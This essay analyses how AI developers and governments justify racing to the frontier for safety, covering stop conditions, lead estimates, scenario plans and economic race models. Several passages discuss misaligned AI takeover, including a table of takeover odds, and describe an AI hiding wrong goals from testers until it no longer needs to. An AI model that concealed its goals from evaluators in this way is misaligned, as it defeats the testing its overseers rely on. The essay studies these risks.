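# Safety-first race strategies for frontier AI under commercial and national competition

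## What a safety-first race strategy is

A safety-first race strategy is a plan to stay at or near the front of artificial intelligence (AI) development for the sake of safety, with stated conditions for slowing or stopping. The best-known companies following it are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Both are American, and both have warned for years that advanced AI could do enormous harm. The strategy is their justification for building it anyway. Governments can follow it too, when they argue that a careful country should lead to prevent a careless one from doing so.

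A safety-first race strategy has three parts: a reason to be at the front, a use for that position, and stop conditions, which are stated circumstances in which the developer must slow down, hold back a model or stop. The first two parts both favour speed, so without stop conditions the strategy is hard to tell from ordinary competition.

### The frontier and who can afford it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the work of building their successors. A frontier developer is a company that does this work. In a 2024 study of training costs, the research group Epoch AI defined the term more precisely, counting a model as frontier if it ranked in the top ten by training computation when it came out. Training means fitting a model to huge amounts of data, which takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months.

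Developers keep buying more computation ("compute") because it makes their models better. According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), several of the company's future founders worked out "scaling laws" in 2019, which showed that models improve predictably as they grow and train on more data. Developers who want to lead next year therefore have a known but expensive way to try. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows about fivefold a year. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* shows that the most expensive single training run cost under a million dollars a decade ago and costs hundreds of millions now, roughly ten times more than in 2023.

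Besides the training run itself, a developer pays for experiments beforehand and for serving customers afterwards. Anthropic's prospectus for its public share offering, filed in October 2026, gives an idea of the total. It lists $8.945 billion in compute and infrastructure expense for the first half of the year, against revenue of $16.286 billion (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*). Based on the same filing, Forlini (2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*) reported planned compute spending of up to $567 billion, while the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*) put the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. Mowshowitz was counting commitments, which may explain some of the gap.

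Few organisations can raise money on this scale, and most of them are in the United States or China. Frontier training takes capital, advanced chips, data centres with enough electricity, and experienced engineers. American developers have access to deep capital markets and the big cloud companies. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*), all of which also compete with it. American companies also design most of the leading chips, and the US government restricts sales of the best ones to China. China has large technology companies, plenty of engineers, and developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Smaller Chinese developers have found public investors too, with MiniMax and Z.ai both listing in Hong Kong in January 2026. Followers may also be able to spend less on experiments,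 because the leader has already found out what works. Epoch AI checked this against the accounts of MiniMax and Z.ai and found that MiniMax's spending fitted the idea but Z.ai's did not, so the question remains open.

A developer that wants to be at the frontier for safety's sake must persuade investors and customers to cover these costs, and they may have priorities other than safety.

### A reason, a use and a condition

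Anthropic explained in *Core views* why it works at the frontier. It argued that some of the worst dangers might appear only in systems near human level. It also said that some safety methods work only on large models, and that researchers need to see how methods behave as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing proof will, in its view, have to come from them. Anthropic granted that its argument would fail if small models could teach researchers enough, but it did not believe they could.

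In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive explained that slowing down had made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to act coherently in the world or to deceive anyone much (Amodei, 2026). Working on their alignment risks, he wrote, would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. But Anthropic published its case for doing safety research at the frontier that same year. If researchers could learn so little from those models, being at the frontier enabled less safety research than the company implied. The best reply is probably that a company can't arrive at the frontier on the day the research becomes useful, so it has to be there already, with the staff and the money. That reply is reasonable, but it also justifies years of racing before most of the benefit arrives.

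Other reasons have less to do with research. OpenAI's founding-era argument was that a group that only did policy and safety advocacy would not have enough influence. Amodei adds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. This geopolitical reason carries over most easily to governments, since it concerns which country leads more than how any particular company behaves.

A leading developer can study its own models, publish safety methods for others to adopt, and speak to lawmakers with some authority. It can also try to start a "race to the top", in which its visible good practice pushes rivals to match it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) admits that being ahead gives a company more influence over others but "also accelerates the field". A safety-first racer therefore helps create the problem it wants time to solve, and the strategy works only if the safety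 gains outweigh the acceleration.

Stop conditions are supposed to cover the case where the strategy's assumptions are wrong. Anthropic's *Core views* outlines one. It describes optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios, and in the pessimistic one AI safety is essentially unsolvable. Anthropic would then gather the evidence and warn the world's institutions so that they could prevent the development of dangerous AI. In a slightly less pessimistic scenario, its response could include halting AI progress while safety research caught up. The company also said it planned to commit publicly to building models beyond a certain capability only if safety standards could be met. Those commitments became its Responsible Scaling Policy.

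Outsiders can check a condition like this only if it names an event they could recognise and an action that must follow. It also helps a great deal if someone other than the developer decides whether the event has happened. Few of the conditions in this field meet all three criteria. "Safety is unsolvable" is not an event that anyone can observe at a particular time, and Anthropic itself warned that the signs might be sudden and hard to spot.

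### Plain racing, and pausing

In plain racing, a rival's progress determines the timetable, and no stated safety finding would change it. In late 2022, for example, OpenAI learned that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, immediately told employees to fast-track a competing product, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*, which relies on four people familiar with the matter. ChatGPT came out two weeks later. OpenAI already had a stop condition at the time, so the term "plain racing" fits this episode better than the company as a whole.

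The episode is uncomfortable for Anthropic too. It had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and, by its own account, chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. Word that the model existed was apparently enough to add to competitive pressure, even without a release.

People who want a pause or a ban want everyone to stop, whoever is ahead, and do not seek to be at the front themselves. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Amodei still rejects this approach as infeasible and undesirable, citing authoritarian rivals, the benefits of AI, and his belief that safe development is possible. He instead proposes pacing, which means deliberately limiting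 how fast frontier capabilities advance without halting development. Pacing is part of a safety-first race strategy because the developers at the front stay there but move more slowly.

Safety-first racing overlaps with support for a pause, and Anthropic's own pessimistic scenario ends in something very like one. The two sides disagree largely about what developers should do by default. Advocates of a pause want them to stop until there is good reason to go on, while safety-first racers want to keep going until they have good reason not to.

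### From the OpenAI Charter to Anthropic

The idea entered corporate policy in 2018 with the Charter of OpenAI, then a small non-profit laboratory. The Charter contains all three parts of the idea. OpenAI's mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits everyone. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI wrote that to have any influence on the outcome, it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities". It would use that position to do safety research, share the results and steer how AGI was used.

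The stop condition applied to the end of the race, when developers might have no time left for precautions. OpenAI said it would "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

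A leader with a rival close behind takes less care over safety because it fears losing. If the rival drops out and lends the leader its staff and computers, the leader can be more careful. OpenAI later used the clause to reassure people about its incentives, mentioning it in *Planning for AGI and beyond* alongside the cap it then had on shareholders' returns.

This stop condition is unusually concrete because it specifies a probability, a time span and an action, but it has two large gaps. OpenAI decides which rivals count as value-aligned, and it has no obligation to those that don't. The clause therefore lets OpenAI keep racing against a reckless competitor, when the race would be most dangerous.

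Anthropic came out of a split at OpenAI, where Amodei had been research director and led the teams behind the GPT-2 and GPT-3 language models. Toward the end of 2020, a group formed around him to start a new company, and he, his sister Daniela and nearly a dozen other employees soon left. A Wall Street Journal account, reprinted by To Vima, lists safety concerns among the motives, along with personal wounds and long fights over power and credit. In his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a memo contrasting "market" companies, which hope to improve the world by selling products, with "public-good" companies, which would do safety research and address the dangers of AGI. His ideal was 75% public good and 25% market. Anthropic started in 2021 with seven co-founders. It is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that requires it to balance its stockholders' financial interests against a stated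 public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

Anthropic's founders made a different bet from the one in the Charter. The clause was meant to make the race safer by removing a competitor, whereas Anthropic added one, hoping that a careful developer would change how the others behaved. Both approaches can be right in different circumstances, but a safety-minded group in second place would stop competing under the first and keep competing under the second.

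### Testing for dilution and capture

A safety-first race strategy can go wrong through dilution, which means that its stop conditions weaken while its name and stated purpose stay the same. Readers can check for dilution by comparing an earlier text with a later one to see whether a stop condition has disappeared, become vague or come to depend on rivals. Dependence on rivals counts as dilution when a rival's conduct releases the developer from a duty. The Charter clause also mentions rivals, but it doesn't count because a rival's progress creates the duty.

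OpenAI is a clear test case. In April 2026, Altman (2026) published a new statement of how the company works, *Our principles*, which keeps the mission almost word for word. Altman expects that OpenAI will at times have to work with states, international bodies and rival developers until serious problems are well enough in hand, "before proceeding further". Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles*, compared it with the Charter and found that the new statement doesn't mention stepping aside for another project. It also drops the probability and the two-year span, and replaces a commitment with an expectation. It is broader in one respect, because it covers unsolved safety problems in general and not only a rival's success. OpenAI had not withdrawn the old promise, since the Charter was still on its website in June 2026 with the clause intact. The promise should therefore be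 classed as "made vague" rather than "removed", with some doubt about which document governs.

Some changes of wording don't change a company's safety conditions. Gioino (2026) reported in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission when it restructured into a for-profit business. The change may be strong evidence of OpenAI's priorities, but the word never obliged the company to stop doing anything. Conditions can also return. In November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people.

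Anthropic's texts should be treated the same way. In 2023 the company wrote that it should always act as if it might be in a pessimistic scenario unless it had sufficient evidence that it was not. In November 2026 Amodei wrote that he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The burden of proof seems to have shifted from needing evidence before relaxing to needing a change of mind before stopping. But Amodei's remark is a parenthesis in an essay, not company policy, so I would not base a verdict on it.

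Mowshowitz raises a stronger worry based on the prospectus. As he reads it, Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators (outside examiners with continuing, employee-like access) whatever others do, but will pace its development only if the whole industry does. That certainly makes its pacing depend on rivals. It dilutes Anthropic's commitment only if the company had promised to pace alone, and Amodei's September essay already treated pacing as something that needs industry-wide coordination. In November he reported some first voluntary steps.

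Capture is a different failure, in which groups use a strategy's arguments or institutions to pursue another aim, such as growth, sales or military advantage. It can happen while every stop condition remains in the written strategy, so comparing texts will not reveal it. The test is to ask who now uses the argument, and for what. If someone cites the dangers of losing the lead to ask for faster construction or bigger contracts, without naming a condition under which anyone would slow down, they are using the argument for a different aim.

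A small early example comes from inside OpenAI. According to To Vima, in autumn 2017 an ethics and policy adviser hired by Amodei told the leadership that OpenAI could help companies, and eventually the US government, coordinate internationally on advanced AI. This gave Brockman the idea that OpenAI could raise money by selling AGI to governments, specifically the nuclear powers of the United Nations Security Council. Amodei was appalled and considered quitting. OpenAI only toyed with the idea, but a proposal for coordination had led to a proposal for sales within one organisation, without anyone needing to be cynical.

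Capture is harder to identify when the people who first made an argument also profit from it. The same account describes an internal brand strategy at Anthropic that presents the company as the "healthy alternative" to its rivals. Commercial use of the argument does not prove capture by itself, because the race to the top depends on customers and recruits rewarding safety. It would be evidence of capture if a company kept advertising its caution after dropping the conditions that made it cautious.

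## Versions of the strategy and how much time a lead buys

People who want careful developers or careful countries to lead in AI disagree about what the lead is for. Anthropic mostly wants influence over rival companies. The "entente" strategy, which Amodei proposed in 2024, would use the lead to make democracies militarily superior. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that writes detailed scenarios of AI development, has described two other plans, in which the United States uses its lead time for safety work. How well any of these strategies could work depends on the length of the lead, which most recent estimates put at well under a year.

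### The race to the top

Amodei's case for Anthropic begins with the claim that the chance of disaster from AI depends on the choices of the people who build and govern it. But many actors can build powerful AI, so a company can't remove the danger just by being careful with its own models. It also has to change what the others do. Anthropic hopes to do this by publishing its safety methods, attracting talented people with its responsible practices, and sharing analyses of risk that help the public oversee the industry.

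Hiring is the mechanism Amodei explains in most detail. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, he says, and many joined because of a responsible practice it was known for. He asks these recruits to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has sometimes seen similar effects with customers and the media.

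This is plausible, since frontier developers compete hard for a small pool of experienced people. But Amodei names no practice and no rival in the passage, so it is hard to judge how often the mechanism has worked or for which practices. It should work best for practices that recruits notice and like. A company that quietly delays a model may get little credit from recruits, and a rival probably won't give up a year's revenue to win back a few engineers.

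In November 2026 Amodei wrote that the lead in a race to the top is meant to get competitors to raise their standards. The aim isn't to rush to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He says the approach still works to some extent, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. The race to the top is therefore the least demanding version of the strategy, because it doesn't require a lead of any particular length. It is also vague about slowing down, leaving Anthropic alone to decide when a model looks unsafe enough to hold back or when to stop altogether.

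Amodei disavows racing, but his insistence that authoritarian states must not build AI first sounds much more like support for a race. The two positions are consistent only if companies should follow one strategy and countries another.

### An entente of democracies

Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* sets out the strategy for countries. A coalition of democracies would try to gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, even a temporary one, by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly, and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would then use AI to achieve military superiority, while offering a share of AI's benefits to any country that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, and eventually they would do better to stop competing and accept the same offer.

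For this strategy to work, AI has to turn into military and economic strength fairly quickly, and chip restrictions have to slow adversaries more than they spur them to make their own chips. The coalition's members also have to stay democratic and keep control of their AI while moving fast. The restrictions could in principle help them keep control, since the coalition could use each month an adversary loses to proceed more cautiously.

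The entente as first proposed has a reason to lead and a use for the lead, but the essay doesn't specify a test result or level of capability at which the democracies would slow down. Governments would presumably have to set that threshold.

Amodei's three-step plan of September 2026 fills part of the gap. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, democratic governments and industry would govern the pace of AI together, and the United States would seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls on chips. Those controls carry over from 2024, but they now protect a lead that the democracies might partly give up by slowing down. Scaling quickly still conflicts with governing the pace, and it is hard to decide how much of the lead to give up.

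### Plans B and C

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends a verified slowdown agreed with China, which it calls Plan A. It also describes what the United States might do without such a deal. Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's executive director, explained the alternatives in a July interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. In Plan D, the default, companies race one another as fast as they can, and the United States races China. In Plan C, the United States still races China but "burns" some of its lead on guardrails. In Plan B, it also attacks the Chinese programme so that it has more lead to burn.

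In the Plan B scenario, the US president announces an American-led coalition and merges the staff, computers and algorithms of the major US companies into one project under presidential control. In Hamamoto's (2026) summary, *What Is AI 2040?*, other countries then ask how they can check what the project is doing, but the United States won't let foreign inspectors into its data centres. Cyberattacks lead to physical sabotage, and by 2031 the president is under pressure either to hand control to the AIs or to escalate towards war. The lead is meant to give time for safety work, and the president decides when to use it, but the attacks that extend it also give China stronger reasons to hurry and to strike back. The scenario also raises the concern that a government could adopt the sabotage without the slowdown.

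Plan C comes in two forms. In the weaker one, the leading company slows down for at least a month without any domestic regulation. In the stronger one, called C+, American regulation and measures such as export controls provide at least two months. In the group's story, the leading company reluctantly pauses just before AI can fully automate AI research. Its competitors catch up and China gets closer. The companies then tell the president that they can put a fifth of their computing power into safety research and still stay comfortably ahead of China. Development then resumes.

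In this story, danger prompts a slowdown that ends because of rivals, and work can restart without anyone having to show that the model is safe. Kokotajlo says that anyone following Plan C would have to keep the regulations modest enough to beat China, which he thinks limits the total delay to a few months.

Eli Lifland, another author of *AI 2040*, estimated how each plan would turn out if the United States attempted it from early 2029. Hamamoto reports Lifland's median guesses and the range that five of the authors gave for the chance of each plan happening.

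| Plan | Time from automated coding to AI capable of taking over | Chance of avoiding takeover by misaligned AI | Chance that the plan happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: sabotage China | About 3 years with physical attacks, 2 with cyberattacks only | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+: domestic regulation | About 1.5 years | 45% | 8–25% |
| C: leading company slows alone | About 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
| D: race at nearly full speed | About 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |

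Lifland says he is very unsure of the precise figures. They also warrant caution because Plan C lasts only about five weeks longer than Plan D, yet its estimated chance of avoiding a takeover is fifteen percentage points higher. Five extra weeks can hardly explain that difference alone. The estimate makes more sense if a company willing to slow down at all is also more careful in other ways and spends more on safety throughout. The authors also disagree widely about Plan C, with two putting the chance of a misaligned takeover at roughly 70% and another at about 20%.

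### How long the lead is

The usual way to measure a lead is to compare test scores. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and counts the days since the best closed models had the same score. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. This lag grows by a day each day until a better open model comes out, then drops suddenly.

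Other measures give different estimates. Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed by four months on average since January 2026 on its capabilities index, which combines many tests. In October it put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions are unpublished. Developers can tune their models to public tests, intentionally or not, so the longer figure may be more accurate. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* put the historical gap at 6 to 18 months.

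Measured in benchmark points, the lead can look even smaller. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the Chinese model, released in October, scored 55 on an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53.

These figures only approximate the American lead over China, because they cover released models and developers in both countries may have better unreleased ones. China's best model also may not be open-weight, though Kimi's score shows that China is no further behind than Kimi is. Three months is therefore a reasonable working figure for the lead in general capability, with perhaps six months in cybersecurity.

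### A lead budget

Suppose the leader is three months ahead and wants to keep one month in reserve, because it can't measure a rival's progress exactly. It then has two months to spend. If it stops completely while the rival keeps going at the leader's normal speed, the pause can last two months. If it works at half speed, it loses half a month of lead each month, so the slowdown can last four months. At four-fifths speed it can last ten. The general formula is

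duration = (L − R) ÷ (1 − p),

where L is the lead in months, R is the reserve, and p is the leader's speed as a share of its full speed.

The leader gives up two months of progress in every case. A gentler slowdown spreads that loss over a longer period, which can still help because safety researchers get more time with each generation of models. In the Plan C story, the companies' offer of a fifth of their computers is less generous than it looks. If speed falls in proportion to computing power, the leader loses only a fifth of a month of progress every month.

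If researchers found a serious fault in a model and had to train it again, retraining could use up the whole two months. Kokotajlo expects developers to have to halt and reassess several times on the way to superintelligence. He gives other reasons why three months would be far too short to solve alignment. A capable AI with the wrong goals could hide them until it no longer had to, so developers can't rely on repeated testing and fixing. Safe training methods may also take longer to run. He isn't sure that even a decade would be enough for human researchers working alone.

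Amodei is more hopeful that developers can build AI safely if they slow down enough. But a three-month lead doesn't determine how much slowing is enough, and if Kokotajlo is even roughly right, the present lead is too short for the slowdown needed under any version of the strategy. It could still allow time for smaller measures, such as a round of outside testing or better safeguards against misuse.

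In cybersecurity, a lead of six and a half months leaves five and a half months after the same one-month reserve. Software makers could use that time to repair flaws before attackers can download a model as good at hacking as today's best. The lead protects them less than it seems to, because weaker models can already do damage. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report that GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update.

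A single company's lead is much shorter than a country's. In 2025 the AI Futures Project predicted that the leading companies would be three to nine months apart, but when it checked in February 2026, the gap was closer to zero to two months, according to Hamamoto. If the front-runner kept one month of its lead in reserve, it would have at most one month left to use. If Anthropic or OpenAI stopped for two months, an American competitor would pass it long before China did. The American companies share the lead over China, and only a government or an agreement among them can let them all use it together. This is the strongest argument for C+ over a slowdown by one company.

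### Copying, theft and faster research

The budget assumes that the rival's speed doesn't depend on what the leader does, but it might, and distillation is one reason. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The follower then doesn't have to discover everything the leader did. This requires access to the stronger model, so every public release gives followers something to learn from. A leader that holds back its best model protects its lead but gives up the revenue that pays for the next one.

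The AI Futures Project argued in August 2026 that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to distil and fewer advanced algorithms to obtain through leaks. If losing those sources halved a rival's speed, the leader could pause for four months instead of two. In the extreme case, a rival that could only copy would catch up with the leader but never overtake it.

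China's developers are probably not in that position. The commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, describes how American agencies and companies stepped up their accusations of distillation, and their defences against it, in the autumn of 2026. Chinese developers then released little of note for about two months, which many people took as proof that they had depended on copying. Then Kimi K3.1 Pro came out and closed most of the gap. Moonshot had already credited the jump in its earlier K3 model to original changes to the architecture, though it has an obvious interest in saying so. K3.1 Pro may also have benefited from answers collected before the defences tightened. Still, its release is strong evidence that distillation doesn't explain all of the Chinese developers' progress. Planners should expect a Chinese slowdown to be partial.

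The extent of copying also matters for the rules a country might adopt under C+. One option in the AI Futures Project's August proposals would let companies automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. If China is three months behind and has no such rule, its researchers could use AI assistants roughly six months more advanced than those allowed in American companies. The rule would gain time overall only if China's progress depends heavily on America's.

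A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. A thief who takes the leader's newest weights erases its lead in available capability overnight, and can use the model to help build the next one. The leader keeps its staff, its computers and any research the thief didn't get, so it may pull ahead again, but it can't use the lost lead to pause. A plan that relies on a pause therefore needs strong security before the pause begins, and a two-month pause gives thieves another two months to steal the unfinished model.

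AI that speeds up AI research would do the most to change how much a month's lead is worth. In the *AI 2040* story of an unrestrained race, AI that fully automates coding makes software research five times as fast as it is today. A few months later, AI that outperforms human researchers makes it 25 times as fast, and by the end of the same year, AI that beats top experts makes it 250 times as fast. These speeds are the authors' guesses, and the dates are part of a fictional scenario. Kokotajlo thinks there is about an even chance that AI will have fully automated AI research by the end of 2028.

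At 25 times today's speed, a three-month lead is worth more than six years of research at the present rate. A rival going through the same stages may still be exactly three months behind on the calendar, but the gap in their capabilities will be enormous. A pause of any given length gives up much more progress. Errors in estimating the lead also matter more, because a leader that overestimates its lead by a month has misjudged its rival by two years' worth of research at today's rate.

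Safety research could speed up as well, and this is the best hope for anyone relying on a short lead. Millions of fast AI researchers might achieve more in a month than people would in years. But people would need to trust those AIs to do the research honestly, and much of the research is meant to find out whether they can be trusted. Even Kokotajlo thinks that a billion trustworthy AI researchers, thinking a hundred times faster than people, could plausibly solve alignment in a few years, which is encouraging but still longer than a short lead.

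### Would the leader spend it?

The AI Futures Project expects the winner of the race to have only a small lead and not to slow down alone to reduce the risk of extinction. A lead brings customers and investors, and a company that gives it up by slowing down can't be sure of getting it back. The people deciding may also believe that they are more responsible than whoever would overtake them, and so treat reasons for caution as reasons to keep going.

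There is some evidence, however, that a leader would give up something for safety. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. The company held back the first Claude in 2022 and recently delayed a training run. But these sacrifices are much smaller than those Plans B and C need, and none came when AI could automate AI research and each month was worth years of progress.

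Governments may find it easier to slow down than companies, since a law can stop domestic competitors from taking advantage. But they still face competition from other countries. Scott Alexander, who contributed to Plan A, describes the expected objection in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*: if the United States slows down or regulates alone, China will carry on and gain a dangerous strategic advantage. This objection is strongest if China can innovate independently. If China mostly follows American advances, the United States could slow down for longer than the budget suggests.

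### Does winning give control?

Every national version of the strategy assumes that reaching advanced AI first secures a lasting advantage. Even a small advantage could grow. Alexander gives the example of an American economy that grows by 150% a year while China's grows by 100%. After ten years, the ratio of the American economy to China's would be about nine times what it was at the start. An early lead in AI could compound in a similar way if it brought more chips, better robots and faster research. This is probably the best argument that a temporary lead could become permanent.

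That counts as winning, however, only if people control the AI that does the work. Kokotajlo thinks loss of control is more likely than not under present conditions. He contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, which are extremely unlikely to turn on the country that owns them. A short lead is most decisive when AI improves very fast, which is also when developers have the least time to check what they have built. If AI improves slowly, the leader has a better chance of keeping control, but its rivals have more time to catch up, copy or steal. The entente strategy depends on a middle case, in which progress is slow enough to manage and chip restrictions keep adversaries behind for years. This is possible, but a gap of three months after years of American chip controls is not very encouraging.

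The AI Futures Project expects that, if companies succeed in aligning their systems, a tiny group or even one person could control the world's only superintelligences for some months. An American victory might then leave one chief executive or president with powers that no democracy would choose to grant. That would defeat much of the purpose of the entente, which was to keep such power from autocrats.

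In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that destabilising AI developments could upset the balance of power and make war between great powers more likely. They expect states to sabotage a rival that seems close to dominance, much as the United States sabotages China in Plan B. A country with a short lead would then have to defend its data centres while staying ahead, and its rivals would have more reason to attack as it came closer to winning.

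Some critics deny that there is anything to win. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, by Mowshowitz, quotes the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who describes a gulf between people who think superintelligence implies something close to omnipotence and people, like him, who don't. If Lee is right, a three-month lead gives a country better products and weapons for three months, but no final victory. Racing would then be less dangerous than its opponents fear, but the case for accepting its risks in order to win would mostly disappear too.

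## Why competition lowers safety: models and an experiment

A developer that enters the race for safety's sake adds one more competitor to it. Whether that makes AI safer depends mostly on how the other developers react. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the basic problem: a company that delays a model for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious one. Economists and AI researchers have modeled this problem, but they choose most of the numbers themselves, so we can't use their models to estimate how likely a disaster is. The models are more useful for identifying which assumptions make competition dangerous and what a careful company would have to change.

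### Racing to the precipice

The usual starting point is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It models n teams competing to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI works safely with probability s or causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

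A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is "enmity". At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is small, the teams are so close in ability that skimping on precautions can decide the race.

The report looks for a Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, so that all choose the same s and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/µ. Winning safely instead of letting a rival do so is worth e, and the AI is safe with probability s, so the gain is εse/µ. The cost is the extra risk if the team wins anyway,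 which is ε/n. The two balance when

s = µ ÷ (e × n).

If µ is at least the level of enmity (e) times the number of teams (n), teams take complete precautions. Otherwise the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), which rises with both enmity and the number of teams. When µ and e are both 1, the risk is 50% with two teams and 67% with three.

Enmity matters a great deal for safety-first racing. A developer that believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first has high enmity toward them. The belief may well be correct, but it will lead the developer to take more risks to win. The clause in OpenAI's Charter about assisting a safety-conscious rival has the opposite effect, because under it the rival's success is acceptable.

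Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can make the race more dangerous. Their formulas give these risks for two teams when µ is 1:

| What each team knows | Risk at e = 1 | Risk at e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% |

When teams know everyone's capability, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by e, so it takes little care when a rival is close. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take more risks. As a result, adding teams, which usually increases the danger, can reduce it. At e = 0.5 and µ = 5, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1% with five, because a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field. At µ = 1, however, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56% to 72%. Developers whose leads last only weeks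 are probably closer to the µ = 1 case.

In this model, teams choose once and can't respond to one another. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' top speed. Whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, but keeping pace with safety research is. In between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

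Secrecy does harm here because a firm that can hide new capabilities until it deploys them can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes cheating more attractive. This setting seems closer to that of today's companies, which release models every few months and watch each other closely. Transparency should therefore help when firms can still react, but may hurt when they have only one decision left.

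But profit alone can make firms accept a lot of danger. In the simplest version of Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firms do better by pacing together than by racing together only if the rate of disaster exceeds the profit growth they would give up. Suppose racing would raise both firms' profits by 20% a year, and safety research moves at half the firms' top speed. By pacing, they would give up about 10 percentage points of profit growth a year, so they would prefer to race unless the yearly risk of disaster was above roughly 10%.

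### Racing at a loss

A company has only so many researchers and chips, and any it uses for speed are unavailable for safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models this trade-off. Work on speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while work on safety lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI. In the model, as more firms compete, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

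Beyond a critical market size, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda, an economist at the University of Chicago, explains in an article from the university's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This would explain how executives can sincerely warn of disaster and ask for regulation of the whole industry while spending billions on AI, though it doesn't show that any particular executive is sincere.

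In the same model, more computing resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. When there are few firms, the extra resources also leave more room for safety and can lower the risk of doom, but in a crowded market they raise it. A government that limits chips without knowing which case applies could therefore increase the risk. According to the article, a cautious public project could also help by encouraging private competitors to be more careful.

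*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), a working paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, models two firms over two periods. Each firm can release its AI immediately or spend the first period testing it privately. The AI may be unsafe, in which case the firm pays a liability and withdraws it after one period. A firm that released a safe product first keeps more than half the market when the other arrives. The paper calls this competition a race to the bottom only when both firms release early although their joint profits would be highest if neither did. A second version of the definition applies to social welfare.

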